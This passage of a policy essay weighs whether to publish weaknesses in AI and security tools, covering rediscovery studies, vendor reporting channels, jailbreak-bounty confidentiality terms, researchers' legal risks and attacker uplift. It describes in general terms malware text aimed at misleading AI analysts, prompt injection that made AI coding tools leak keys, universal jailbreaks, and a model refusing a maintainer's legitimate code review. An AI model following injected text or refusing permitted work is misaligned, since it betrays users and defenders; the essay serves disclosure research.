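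But the study could not rule out that some of the pages came from gradient calculations. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

A larger gap is that all the pages came from the set the tool rated as uncertain. A page that fooled the tool completely would have passed as safe and never entered that set, so the search was least likely to find the most successful attacks. It also covered only one tool over one month.

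Later papers report much the same. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google or its AI laboratory, write in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that there are still very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a working system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on tools that watch networks for intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such tools. Both papers cite work by Apruzzese and others on this point, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

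Attackers also learn less from a failed attempt than researchers usually do. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defense, which has four layers. A spammer whose post doesn't appear typically can't tell which layer stopped it. Researchers, by contrast, often study a model in isolation. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% included experiments on real AI systems, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

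The third claim is therefore more believable for some weaknesses than for others. Attackers with access to the tool may well have found any weakness that a person could discover by trial and error. It is much less safe to assume that criminals were first to find a weakness that took a research team months of calculation with full access to the model. A state agency might have done that work, but no public evidence shows that one has. The malware aimed at AI analysts fits this pattern, since writing a misleading paragraph takes little effort and no mathematics.

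### Rediscovery rates before AI

Even if nobody else has found a weakness yet, someone may find it next month. Software researchers have tried to measure how often this happens. The two main studies date from 2017, before AI models could do much of the searching.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organization RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) got rare access to the records of a private group that found vulnerabilities and kept them secret. The records covered more than 200 exploits, collected between 2002 and 2016, for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which have no public patch. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before outsiders found and disclosed the vulnerabilities, although a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half.

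Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. They searched more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for ones that two parties had each reported. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first report.

| Study | What it compared | Share found again |
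|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | One group's secret vulnerabilities with what outsiders disclosed | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year (medians), 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Reports of the same vulnerability by different parties | 12.7% overall: 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives Herr and colleagues' original, higher estimate, that people independently discovered 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. Reviewers questioned the data, and the researchers found that many of the Chrome duplicates were automatic entries from Google's testing software or repeat reports by one person. They published the lower figures three months later.

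The two studies differ partly because they looked at different people. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who hoard vulnerabilities and people who publish them may look for different kinds and use different techniques. The people in the other study were all reporting problems in the same few products. Neither study counted the vulnerabilities that the premise is about, those that criminals found and kept to themselves. Criminals might rediscover vulnerabilities more often or less often than these figures suggest.

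A rediscovery rate is also different from *k*. A 12.7% chance that one other party will find a vulnerability doesn't mean that 12.7% of attackers will know about it. If one criminal group in a thousand finds it and tells nobody, *k* is 0.1%. Even if every rediscovered vulnerability reached all attackers at once, the average value of *k* would be 12.7%, which is still below the 20% needed for publication in the earlier example, where a fix removed 80% of the harm.

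For ordinary software, this may not matter much. A patch that removes 95% of the harm lowers the threshold to 5%, so even modest rediscovery can justify publishing once the patch is out. For the university team's retrained scanner, the threshold was 37.5%. A rediscovery rate that justifies publishing a software vulnerability can therefore be much too low to justify publishing a model weakness.

### What AI has changed

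Those rates are now out of date. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that language models find vulnerabilities as well as almost any security researcher and that attackers can run them as easily as anyone else. Attackers don't need to wait for a published report, because "they can ask their own LLM." Valsorda used to lead the security team for Go, a programming language developed at Google, and for years told new team members that reports from outside researchers deserved special treatment.

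In a footnote to the essay, Valsorda concedes that it is only "sort of" true that anyone can run such a model, but says that models anyone can download will catch up in one to three months. For attackers who can't get the best models, that delay is about as long as many embargoes. The essay gives no count of rediscoveries. Valsorda also writes that the hard part is now deciding which of a model's many suspected vulnerabilities are real, and that attackers probably have the same difficulty. If so, a published report would still save them work, because someone has already confirmed the vulnerability.

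Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly writes in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) that it is seeing a higher rate of rediscovery as models improve. The claim comes from its own experience of reporting vulnerabilities, and is part of why it is shortening its disclosure deadlines, but it gives no figure for the rate. Anthropic has reported many vulnerabilities and is well placed to notice when others report the same ones, though it would mostly learn about people who report what they find.

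There is good reason to expect such a rise. Ablon and Bogart thought overlap was low partly because different people searched in different ways. If everyone gives the same code to similar models, their searches and results become more alike. Anthropic likewise says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

The clearest public case of criminals using AI in this way comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which reported in May 2026 that criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login step. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to find the vulnerability and write the exploit, partly because the code contained a lot of textbook-style explanation and a severity score that the model had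 apparently made up.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google told the vendor about the vulnerability and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably interfered too, and the vendor has since issued a patch. The premise that adversaries know of vulnerabilities defenders don't was plainly true in this case. But Google called it the first such case it had identified, and one case can't show how often criminals find what honest researchers find. The criminals were also prominent and working together, so we can infer little from the case about unskilled individuals.

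All three sources are about ordinary software. A language model can find a vulnerability by reading a program's code, especially when the code is public. A scanner's tendency to miss certain files doesn't come from any line of code, so an attacker has to run the scanner on many files and study the results. AI can help with that, but the attacker still needs access to the scanner. A scanner that anyone can buy is easier to probe unnoticed than a chatbot's filter.

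A 2021 contest gives some idea of how quickly skilled people can get past AI detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues report that contestants received ten phishing pages and had to get them past seven AI detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors within the 42 days allowed. One of those teams was a single person, who needed 12 days. The detectors gave contestants a score after every attempt, which real attackers often don't get, but the contestants didn't have today's AI models.

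The contest suggests that capable attackers with access to a detector will soon find a way past it, but it is less clear that they would all find the same one. The teams may well have used different tricks, and a vendor who blocked one might not have stopped the others. This matters little to a company relying on the detector, but it matters a lot to a researcher who justifies publishing a particular technique by saying that attackers would soon have thought of it.

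### Attackers who copy, and tests nobody sees

A real-world attack does not prove that attackers were ahead of researchers. SentinelLABS credits Check Point with the first public description, in 2025, of malware meant to mislead an AI analyst. The North Korea-linked malware turned up almost a year later. Nothing SentinelLABS reports shows whether its developers had the idea themselves or read about it in Check Point's article or other public research on prompt injection.

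If they did copy it, the case shows that publication informs attackers, so citing the same malware as proof that attackers already knew and that publication did no harm would be circular. An attack supports the premise only if it came before publication, or if there is some other reason to think the attackers worked it out alone. For example, phishers were disguising company logos long before researchers wrote papers about fooling image classifiers, and the criminals in Google's case had their exploit before the vendor knew of any problem.

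The lack of known attacks is just as hard to interpret. AVCheck and its related sites served criminals for more than a decade before the police seized them, and most of the tests presumably left no trace that an antivirus company could see. The known malware aimed at AI malware-analysis tools may also overrepresent failed attacks, because people found these files and read the text in them. If such text worked perfectly, the AI tool would classify the file as harmless and perhaps no person would look at it again.

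This makes the premise very hard to refute. If researchers see attackers using a weakness, the premise is true, and if they don't, its supporters can answer that the attackers are hiding it. The supporters may be right, but if they would believe the premise whatever the evidence showed, they cannot also claim that the evidence supports it.

Finding no traces of an attack is stronger evidence that it isn't happening when the search was more likely to find them. Suppose the university team thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers are using the scanner's weakness, and searches a year of malware for traces of such use. If the search had a 60% chance of finding traces if they existed, and it finds none, the probability falls to 29%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 47%.

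The team could do a search of this kind before deciding what to publish. It could collect malware from the past year that antivirus products missed at first, as Joyce and colleagues did for their challenge set, run it through the scanner, and count how many of the scanner's misses fall into the category the team discovered. Finding 30 such files from real attacks would be good evidence that somebody was already evading the scanner this way. The team would still have to work out whether one gang made all 30 or 30 people made them independently.

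## Who stays uninformed when a weakness is kept private

The second premise of the information-asymmetry argument is that defenders do not know of the weakness. "Defenders" is as broad a word as "adversaries," and in the case of the university team's scanner it covers at least six parties. Two are the vendor and its customers. A third is other vendors, whose scanners may miss the same files, especially if they used similar training data. The rest are regulators, who set security rules for hospitals; other researchers, who could check the 40% figure or look for better defenses; and the patients whose records are at stake, who have probably never heard of the scanner.

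If the team reports its result privately, only the vendor learns of it. The premise still holds for everyone else, unless the vendor tells them.

A vendor may disclose little about a weakness it knows of, as a case from 2025 and 2026 shows. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that prompt injection could make AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub reveal secret access keys. Anthropic's tool reviews proposed code changes for vulnerabilities, so it is an AI security tool. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid Guan $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three published a security advisory or assigned a CVE record.

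Anthropic added to the security notes in its documentation, but a customer who had installed an older version would have had to reread them. Programs that check software for known vulnerabilities rely on CVE records, so they would not have flagged the problem either. Customers could learn of it mainly because Guan went public.

Regulators may not hear of a weakness either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by disclose.io, reviews ten bills, four of them already law, from seven US states. The bills put duties such as incident reporting on large developers of the most advanced models. A company that only sells malware scanners would not have to report anything under these bills, however much malware its scanners miss.

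### Why buyers do not reward better security

Buyers who can't tell how well a product works can't reward the vendor that makes a better one. The economist George Akerlof used the used-car market to explain this problem, and in 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied his explanation to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will pay $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only lemons are left, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

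The same can happen with scanners, as an example with invented prices shows. A hospital would pay $50,000 a year for a scanner that missed 15% of evasive files and $20,000 for one that missed 40%. Both vendors truthfully advertise that their scanners miss only one everyday file in a hundred, so the hospital can't tell the products apart and will pay at most $35,000 for either. If the better scanner costs $40,000 a year to supply, its vendor loses money on every sale and can either leave the market or stop spending on detecting evasive files. Unlike the buyer of a bad car, who finds out when it breaks down, the hospital may never learn what its scanner let through.

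Anderson and Moore later wrote that many software markets, including the one for security software, have aspects of a market for lemons. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, disputes this, arguing that sellers of security know as little as buyers do. The post cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their own security measures as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. The survey is good evidence that buyers can't judge what they have bought, but it provides little evidence about what sellers know.

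The objection fits the scanner before the university team's test, when the vendor knew no more than the hospitals did about evasive files. After a private report, the vendor would know about the 40% and its customers would not. Private reporting can therefore create the information gap between seller and buyer that Akerlof described.

Publishing the figure would not close that gap completely. If the team tested only one scanner, a hospital might switch to an untested rival that missed even more. A vendor that welcomed outside tests could also look worse than one that forbade them.

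The usual remedy is independent evaluation of every product, but Anderson found that how well this works depends on who pays the evaluator. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor pays and can shop around for the easiest evaluator. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed certifications and thought the scheme had failed in all of them, though disputed cases are not a fair sample.

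Anderson also showed what happens when the party that could prevent a failure does not bear the loss. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European banks and suffered much less fraud. The hospital's patients are in much the same position as the British customers.

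### Which reports AI vendors accept

Private notice works only if the vendor accepts the report. Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They searched for each company's reporting policy in the standard files where websites give security contacts, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's own site. They read all the policies they found and analyzed in detail those that mentioned AI weaknesses.

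They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies gave little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI security issues. Developers of AI models did much better than the rest. Only 8% of them lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

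The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the problems they named.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Inputs designed to make a model err | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

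The scanner's missed files come closest to the third row. Four out of five policies accepted such reports, but five is a small number out of 264 companies. Vendors were most willing to hear about familiar security failures and threats to their own property. Their reasons for excluding other problems could often apply to a miss rate too. Eight wanted proof of more serious impact, seven regarded the behavior as expected, and five wanted a problem that could be reproduced reliably. A scanner company could similarly tell the university team that missed files are expected because every scanner misses some.

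A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI weaknesses. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no such language in its policy but fixed a prompt injection problem. Piao and colleagues may also have missed some channels, and their records stop in August 2025. They define AI vendors as developers of advanced models, generative AI applications and the infrastructure for training models, so the figures may not describe established antivirus companies.

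Even someone who finds a weakness and wants to report it may not know which company to tell. Many applications run on another company's model, and users can't always see which one. The application's developer may receive a report about a weakness that only the model's developer can fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors forward such reports or openly state whose models they use.

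### Confidentiality terms

A company may accept reports and still require the finder to keep quiet. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave describe this from experience. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a nonprofit for AI safety research, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers. They write that among developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones), only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

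Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programs for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and, once accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss any jailbreak outside the program without its consent, "even resolved ones." OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applies the agreement to all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. OpenAI's later *Bio Bug Bounty* page still requires researchers to sign one.

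Because these terms have no end date, the public may never learn of a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the terms also keep governments uninformed and leave researchers unsure whether they may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use this agreement.

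A permanent agreement not to publish also reduces the vendor's incentive to fix the weakness promptly. In Schneier's view, private notice depends on the threat of publication, and a researcher who has signed away the right to publish can no longer make that threat.

The companies also decide for themselves how serious a finding is, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a jailbreak one developer puts in its top category might hardly interest another, and that developers have a reason to grade low because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. In Guan's case, however, Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, although it paid only $100. Anthropic has also published a common severity scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

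Some reports seem to lead to no action. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in a model from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Barton-Cooper reported it to the address the company gives for such problems, with redacted evidence that the model had provided instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

The company may have acted on the report without writing back, but Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing. He and Gleave suggest that vendors may ignore reports out of fear of lawsuits, since a record of known risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who gave a similar warning in 2024. The motive is plausible, but nothing shows that it explains why the company didn't reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention understaffing and disorganization as possible causes.

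Anthropic's newer program for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic set up the program after the US government cut off access to its model Claude Fable 5 within days of launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programs differ more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. The newer program shows that a leading developer can accept reports about dangerous jailbreaks without demanding permanent silence.

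### Researchers' legal risk

Sometimes not even the vendor learns of a weakness, because the person who found it is afraid to report it. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) heard from 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents involving legal risk, and from eight lawyers and other professionals who help such researchers.

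*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* summarizes the study by Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in which participants named contract law as a risk most often. Terms of service often restrict testing a product or reporting the results. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, came second, followed by a US copyright law, defamation, Britain's anti-hacking law and fraud. The university team would have to read the scanner's license closely before testing the scanner. If the team published the 40% figure and the vendor disputed it, the vendor could threaten to sue for defamation.

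Some participants had abandoned projects or withheld findings. Others were "stockpiling" vulnerabilities they were afraid to disclose. One of them said a stranger had offered a life-changing sum for the stockpile and a promise of silence. The researcher refused, but a private finding can evidently reach someone other than the vendor.

Park and Thomas sought out people who had experienced legal risk, so their study can't show how common it is. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, found that half had received at least one legal threat. Most respondents did not retract or change their work despite the threats. But a survey of this kind could easily miss people who had given up such work out of fear.

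Researchers can also lose access to the chatbots they test if companies suspend their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that the rules AI companies use against misuse also deter honest testing, because researchers fear suspension or legal action. They proposed a safe harbor, a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

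US law offers some protection of this kind, but mostly for security work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that security researchers have a safe harbor under copyright law and that federal prosecutors have a policy protecting them under the anti-hacking law. AI research done for other purposes has no clear equivalent protection, so the scanner team is probably safer than someone who tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. The ten state bills that disclose.io reviewed would neither make researchers liable nor give them a safe harbor.

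Companies can voluntarily offer researchers legal protection. In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorized, refrain from legal action and waive some of their terms of service (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It doesn't protect researchers from companies that haven't adopted it. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI weaknesses and in 18% of the others.

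### The vendors' side

Vendors have good reasons for some secrecy. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak before the developer can block it, anyone can use it in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but they would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model, which is a reason to keep withholding the exact text but a much weaker reason to permanently hide that the jailbreak existed.

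Vendors also receive many bad reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had already suspended their bounties in January. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Apple has limited how many bugs each researcher can file.

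An unanswered email may therefore just mean that the company has too many to read. But good reports have increased too. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, compared with about $17 million paid to 344 researchers the year before. A vendor that stops reading will miss the good reports along with the bad ones.

Google's objection is more basic. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward program is not "the right format" for problems with what a model says, including jailbreaks. The program rewards reports of attacks that, for example, change a victim's data or leak private information. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote that people should report harmful content through each product's feedback function. That function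 records details, such as the model version, that Google's staff need to diagnose the problem and carry out long-term, model-wide safety training.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes must take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both sides could be right, since blocking a known class may be quick even if making a model resist new classes is slow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback function, which let them label an answer as unsafe but not explain the jailbreak method, and they received no acknowledgment. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google stated that it might take no action.

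The feedback function probably suits an ordinary user who has received one bad answer. It suits a researcher much less well, because the researcher's important finding is that one technique produces many such answers. Google's argument is also about how to report a problem to Google, and doesn't justify keeping everyone else uninformed. If a fix does take a long time, customers who aren't told until it is ready will rely on a weak safeguard in the meantime.

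## What publication gives to attackers

The third premise of the information-asymmetry argument is that publication adds little to what attackers can do. This addition, called uplift, is the difference between what an attacker can do with the publication and without it. To measure uplift, we need to specify the attacker's goal, deadline and budget. Suppose a criminal wants to get one piece of malware past the university team's scanner within a month, for no more than $1,000. If the chance of success is 50% without the team's paper and 70% with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

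The 50% has to include everything the criminal could easily get elsewhere, such as by paying a testing service, asking an AI model or reading an older paper. Leaving these out makes the publication look more dangerous than it is. The deadline also matters. If an expert group would have found the weakness on its own in three months, the paper helps it a great deal with a goal it must reach within a month, but not with one it has a year to reach.

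### Skill and level of detail

The table below gives invented figures for an attacker's chance of getting a piece of malware past the scanner within a month, depending on how much the university team publishes.

| Attacker | Nothing published | Rate | Class of failure | The 400 files | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Competent criminals | 50% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
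| Beginner | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 72% |

Publishing a security tool's miss rate helps no attackers, because it doesn't tell them what to do. Publishing the class of failure helps only the competent criminals, who are in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone." Publishing a working attack tool raises the expert group's chance of success by one percentage point and a beginner's by 70.

Suppose there is one expert group, ten groups of competent criminals and a hundred beginners. Publishing the class of failure would produce about 2 extra successful attackers, publishing the files about 13, and publishing the tool about 74. The expert group fits the claim that "adversaries already know", but nearly everyone who gained from the tool would not have known about the weakness beforehand.

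These totals treat every success as equally harmful, and on that assumption publishing only the class of failure causes about 3% of the extra harm that publishing the tool would. If a criminal group does 50 times as much damage as a beginner, that share rises to more than a third. Withholding the tool therefore protects well against beginners but less well against people who can build their own.

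### Attacks before and after disclosure

The best-known measurement of what happens to attacks when a vulnerability becomes public is more than a decade old and concerns ordinary software. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study first published in 2012, which used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products, including a history of the programs each computer had downloaded. Bilge and Dumitras took vulnerabilities with known disclosure dates, identified malicious files that exploited them, and looked up when those files had first appeared on any of the computers. A file that appeared before the disclosure date was evidence of a zero-day attack.

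This method found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them were exploited before disclosure. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attackers used each of 15 vulnerabilities against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Some attackers already knew about each of the 18 vulnerabilities before then, so the first premise of the information-asymmetry argument was true in every case. But apparently few attackers had this knowledge, or those who had it used it sparingly until it became public.

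The study can't show how much of the rise disclosure caused. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterward, so the two counts aren't quite comparable. A vulnerability may also become public because attacks on it are already spreading, in which case some of the growth would have happened anyway. The 100,000-fold figure is the top of a range that started at a doubling. Bilge and Dumitras did not conclude that full disclosure was a mistake, since publicity might also have led to faster patches, an effect they hadn't measured.

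Many disclosed vulnerabilities attract no known attacks. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites an estimate that attackers exploit about 15% of them, and most attacks target very few of them. Bilge and Dumitras found that when attackers exploited a newly disclosed vulnerability, they started within 30 days of disclosure 42% of the time.

### How soon attacks follow publication

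More recent figures seem to show attackers speeding up, but they measure different things. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, uses investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and reports that the average time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was an estimated −7 days, meaning that exploitation began seven days before the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

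The security company VulnCheck measures time from the day a vulnerability's CVE record appears. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 vulnerabilities added to the company's list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) had counted 884 for 2025, the comparison year. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security company, gives the time until a vulnerability entered CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities.

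| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Average time from patch to exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Garrity | Median time from CVE record to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Garrity | Share exploited by the day of the CVE record | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time to CISA's catalog | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |

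The average can be −7 days even if most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploited nine vulnerabilities three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would be −7. VulnCheck's median is much longer partly because its list includes old vulnerabilities. In 55 of the 495 cases, the first evidence of exploitation came more than four years after the CVE record.

Uplift depends more on the order of events than on their speed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that attackers had exploited 116 of the 495 vulnerabilities by the day the CVE record appeared. Those first attackers can't have learned anything from the record. Another 75 vulnerabilities had their first known exploitation within the next 31 days, and 304 later still. In those cases, attackers may have learned from the publication, or they may have exploited the vulnerabilities earlier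 without anyone noticing.

Even when some attackers exploit a weakness early, others often follow later. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which at least two groups exploited a weakness in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed. Three more groups exploited it after the patches shipped. One of the groups used it to install ransomware. The three later groups could have learned of the weakness from the patches, published research or other criminals.

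Garrity's report also has some evidence that publication gives attackers little on average. New CVE records increased by 45% in half a year, while newly exploited vulnerabilities increased by only 10%. The number that attackers began exploiting within a month of publication stayed at about 200. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI, only 14, or 1.3%, were known to have been exploited, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. Attackers may already have more published vulnerabilities than they can use, so one more may make little difference unless it is unusually easy to exploit or valuable. But evidence of attacks often appears late, so the most recent numbers will probably rise.

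All these figures come from lists of software vulnerabilities, and a scanner's 40% miss rate would not normally get a CVE record. Garrity does find that attackers were especially quick to exploit vulnerabilities in security tools, including Microsoft Defender, but those are faults in the tools' code rather than failures to recognize malware.

### Ten minutes after a fix

In August 2026, the maintainer of the software library cohttp had reason to think that attackers were reacting within minutes. Cohttp helps programs written in the language OCaml send and receive web pages. The maintainer, Madhavapeddy (2026), had received a private report of a bug that could expose files a web server was not supposed to share. The sender had found the bug with Anthropic's model Claude Fable.

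Before studying the proposed fix, Madhavapeddy asked AI models to look for problems in the same area of the code. Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems. His AI agent then produced a working exploit for a test server in under a minute. He posted the fix publicly so that other programmers could check it, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes that matched the bug.

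According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, the developer posted the fix on August 14 and released the corrected version on August 22. For those eight days, anyone could read the fix, but most users had no corrected release to install.

Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were following public code and that a rumor of a bug is now enough for an attacker. This may be right, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because bugs of this type and probes for them are both common. In January 2026, Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy server imitating an AI agent, and the first probes arrived within minutes even though the researchers had published no fix (*Caught in the Wild*, 2026).

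Madhavapeddy doesn't say how often such probes reached the site before August 14. If they normally came at random times, the chance of seeing at least one in any ten minutes would be 15% at a rate of about one an hour, or 0.7% at one a day. The server's logs from the previous month could show which rate is closer to the real one.

The minute it took to build the exploit is better evidence, although Madhavapeddy knew the code well and was testing a server he controlled. It still doesn't show how much a rumor helps, because he doesn't report what the agent could find without a hint. He also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues that tested an agent with and without help. The agent, which used GPT-4, exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when it had their public descriptions and 1 (7%) when it did not.

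GPT-4 is now an old model. A much better one might find most of the vulnerabilities unaided, so a description would add little. Improvements in AI can therefore make a short description more useful to attackers at first, by letting less skilled people act on it, and less useful later, by making it unnecessary. Both effects are probably present today, for attackers with access to different models.

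A description of a scanner's weakness gives a model less information than the cohttp fix did. In that case, both the faulty code and the correction were public, and comparing them shows what was wrong. When a vendor retrains a scanner, it usually publishes neither the retrained model nor the changes to it, so there is nothing to compare.

### The dispute over tools and exploit code

Security professionals have long released programs that carry out real attack techniques so that companies can test their defenses. In his essay *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads simulated attacks at IBM, accepts that every such tool eventually reaches people who use it without permission. Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers, became common in state-backed intrusions almost immediately after its release. Cracked copies of commercial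 tools have also circulated.

Publication can help expert attackers even when it adds nothing to what they could eventually do. State-backed groups, which supposedly need no help, may well have been able to write something like Mimikatz themselves, but using the existing tool evidently took less effort.

Criminals can also abandon a tool. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating intrusions, provided the malware that Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row. Help Net Security reports that it appeared in more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 but 2% in 2025. The decline doesn't show that attackers lost any ability, because they may have moved to other tools.

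In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of Rapid7 argues for releasing exploit code. He acknowledges that unskilled attackers run public exploit code they don't understand, and that this makes attacks more likely. But he thinks skilled attackers will write their own exploits for any valuable vulnerability, and that defenders without code to study can't test whether their alarms would go off. AI now lets security companies turn a published exploit into detection rules within seconds. McKee thinks attackers with exclusive knowledge are much more dangerous than unskilled people with public code.

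McKee's opening example is awkward for his argument. In December 2025, attackers used public code for the React2Shell vulnerability to target more than 50 organizations within hours. McKee doesn't estimate how many attacks the published code prevented, so readers can't compare those with the attacks it enabled. Rapid7 also has a stake in the question because it owns Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits.

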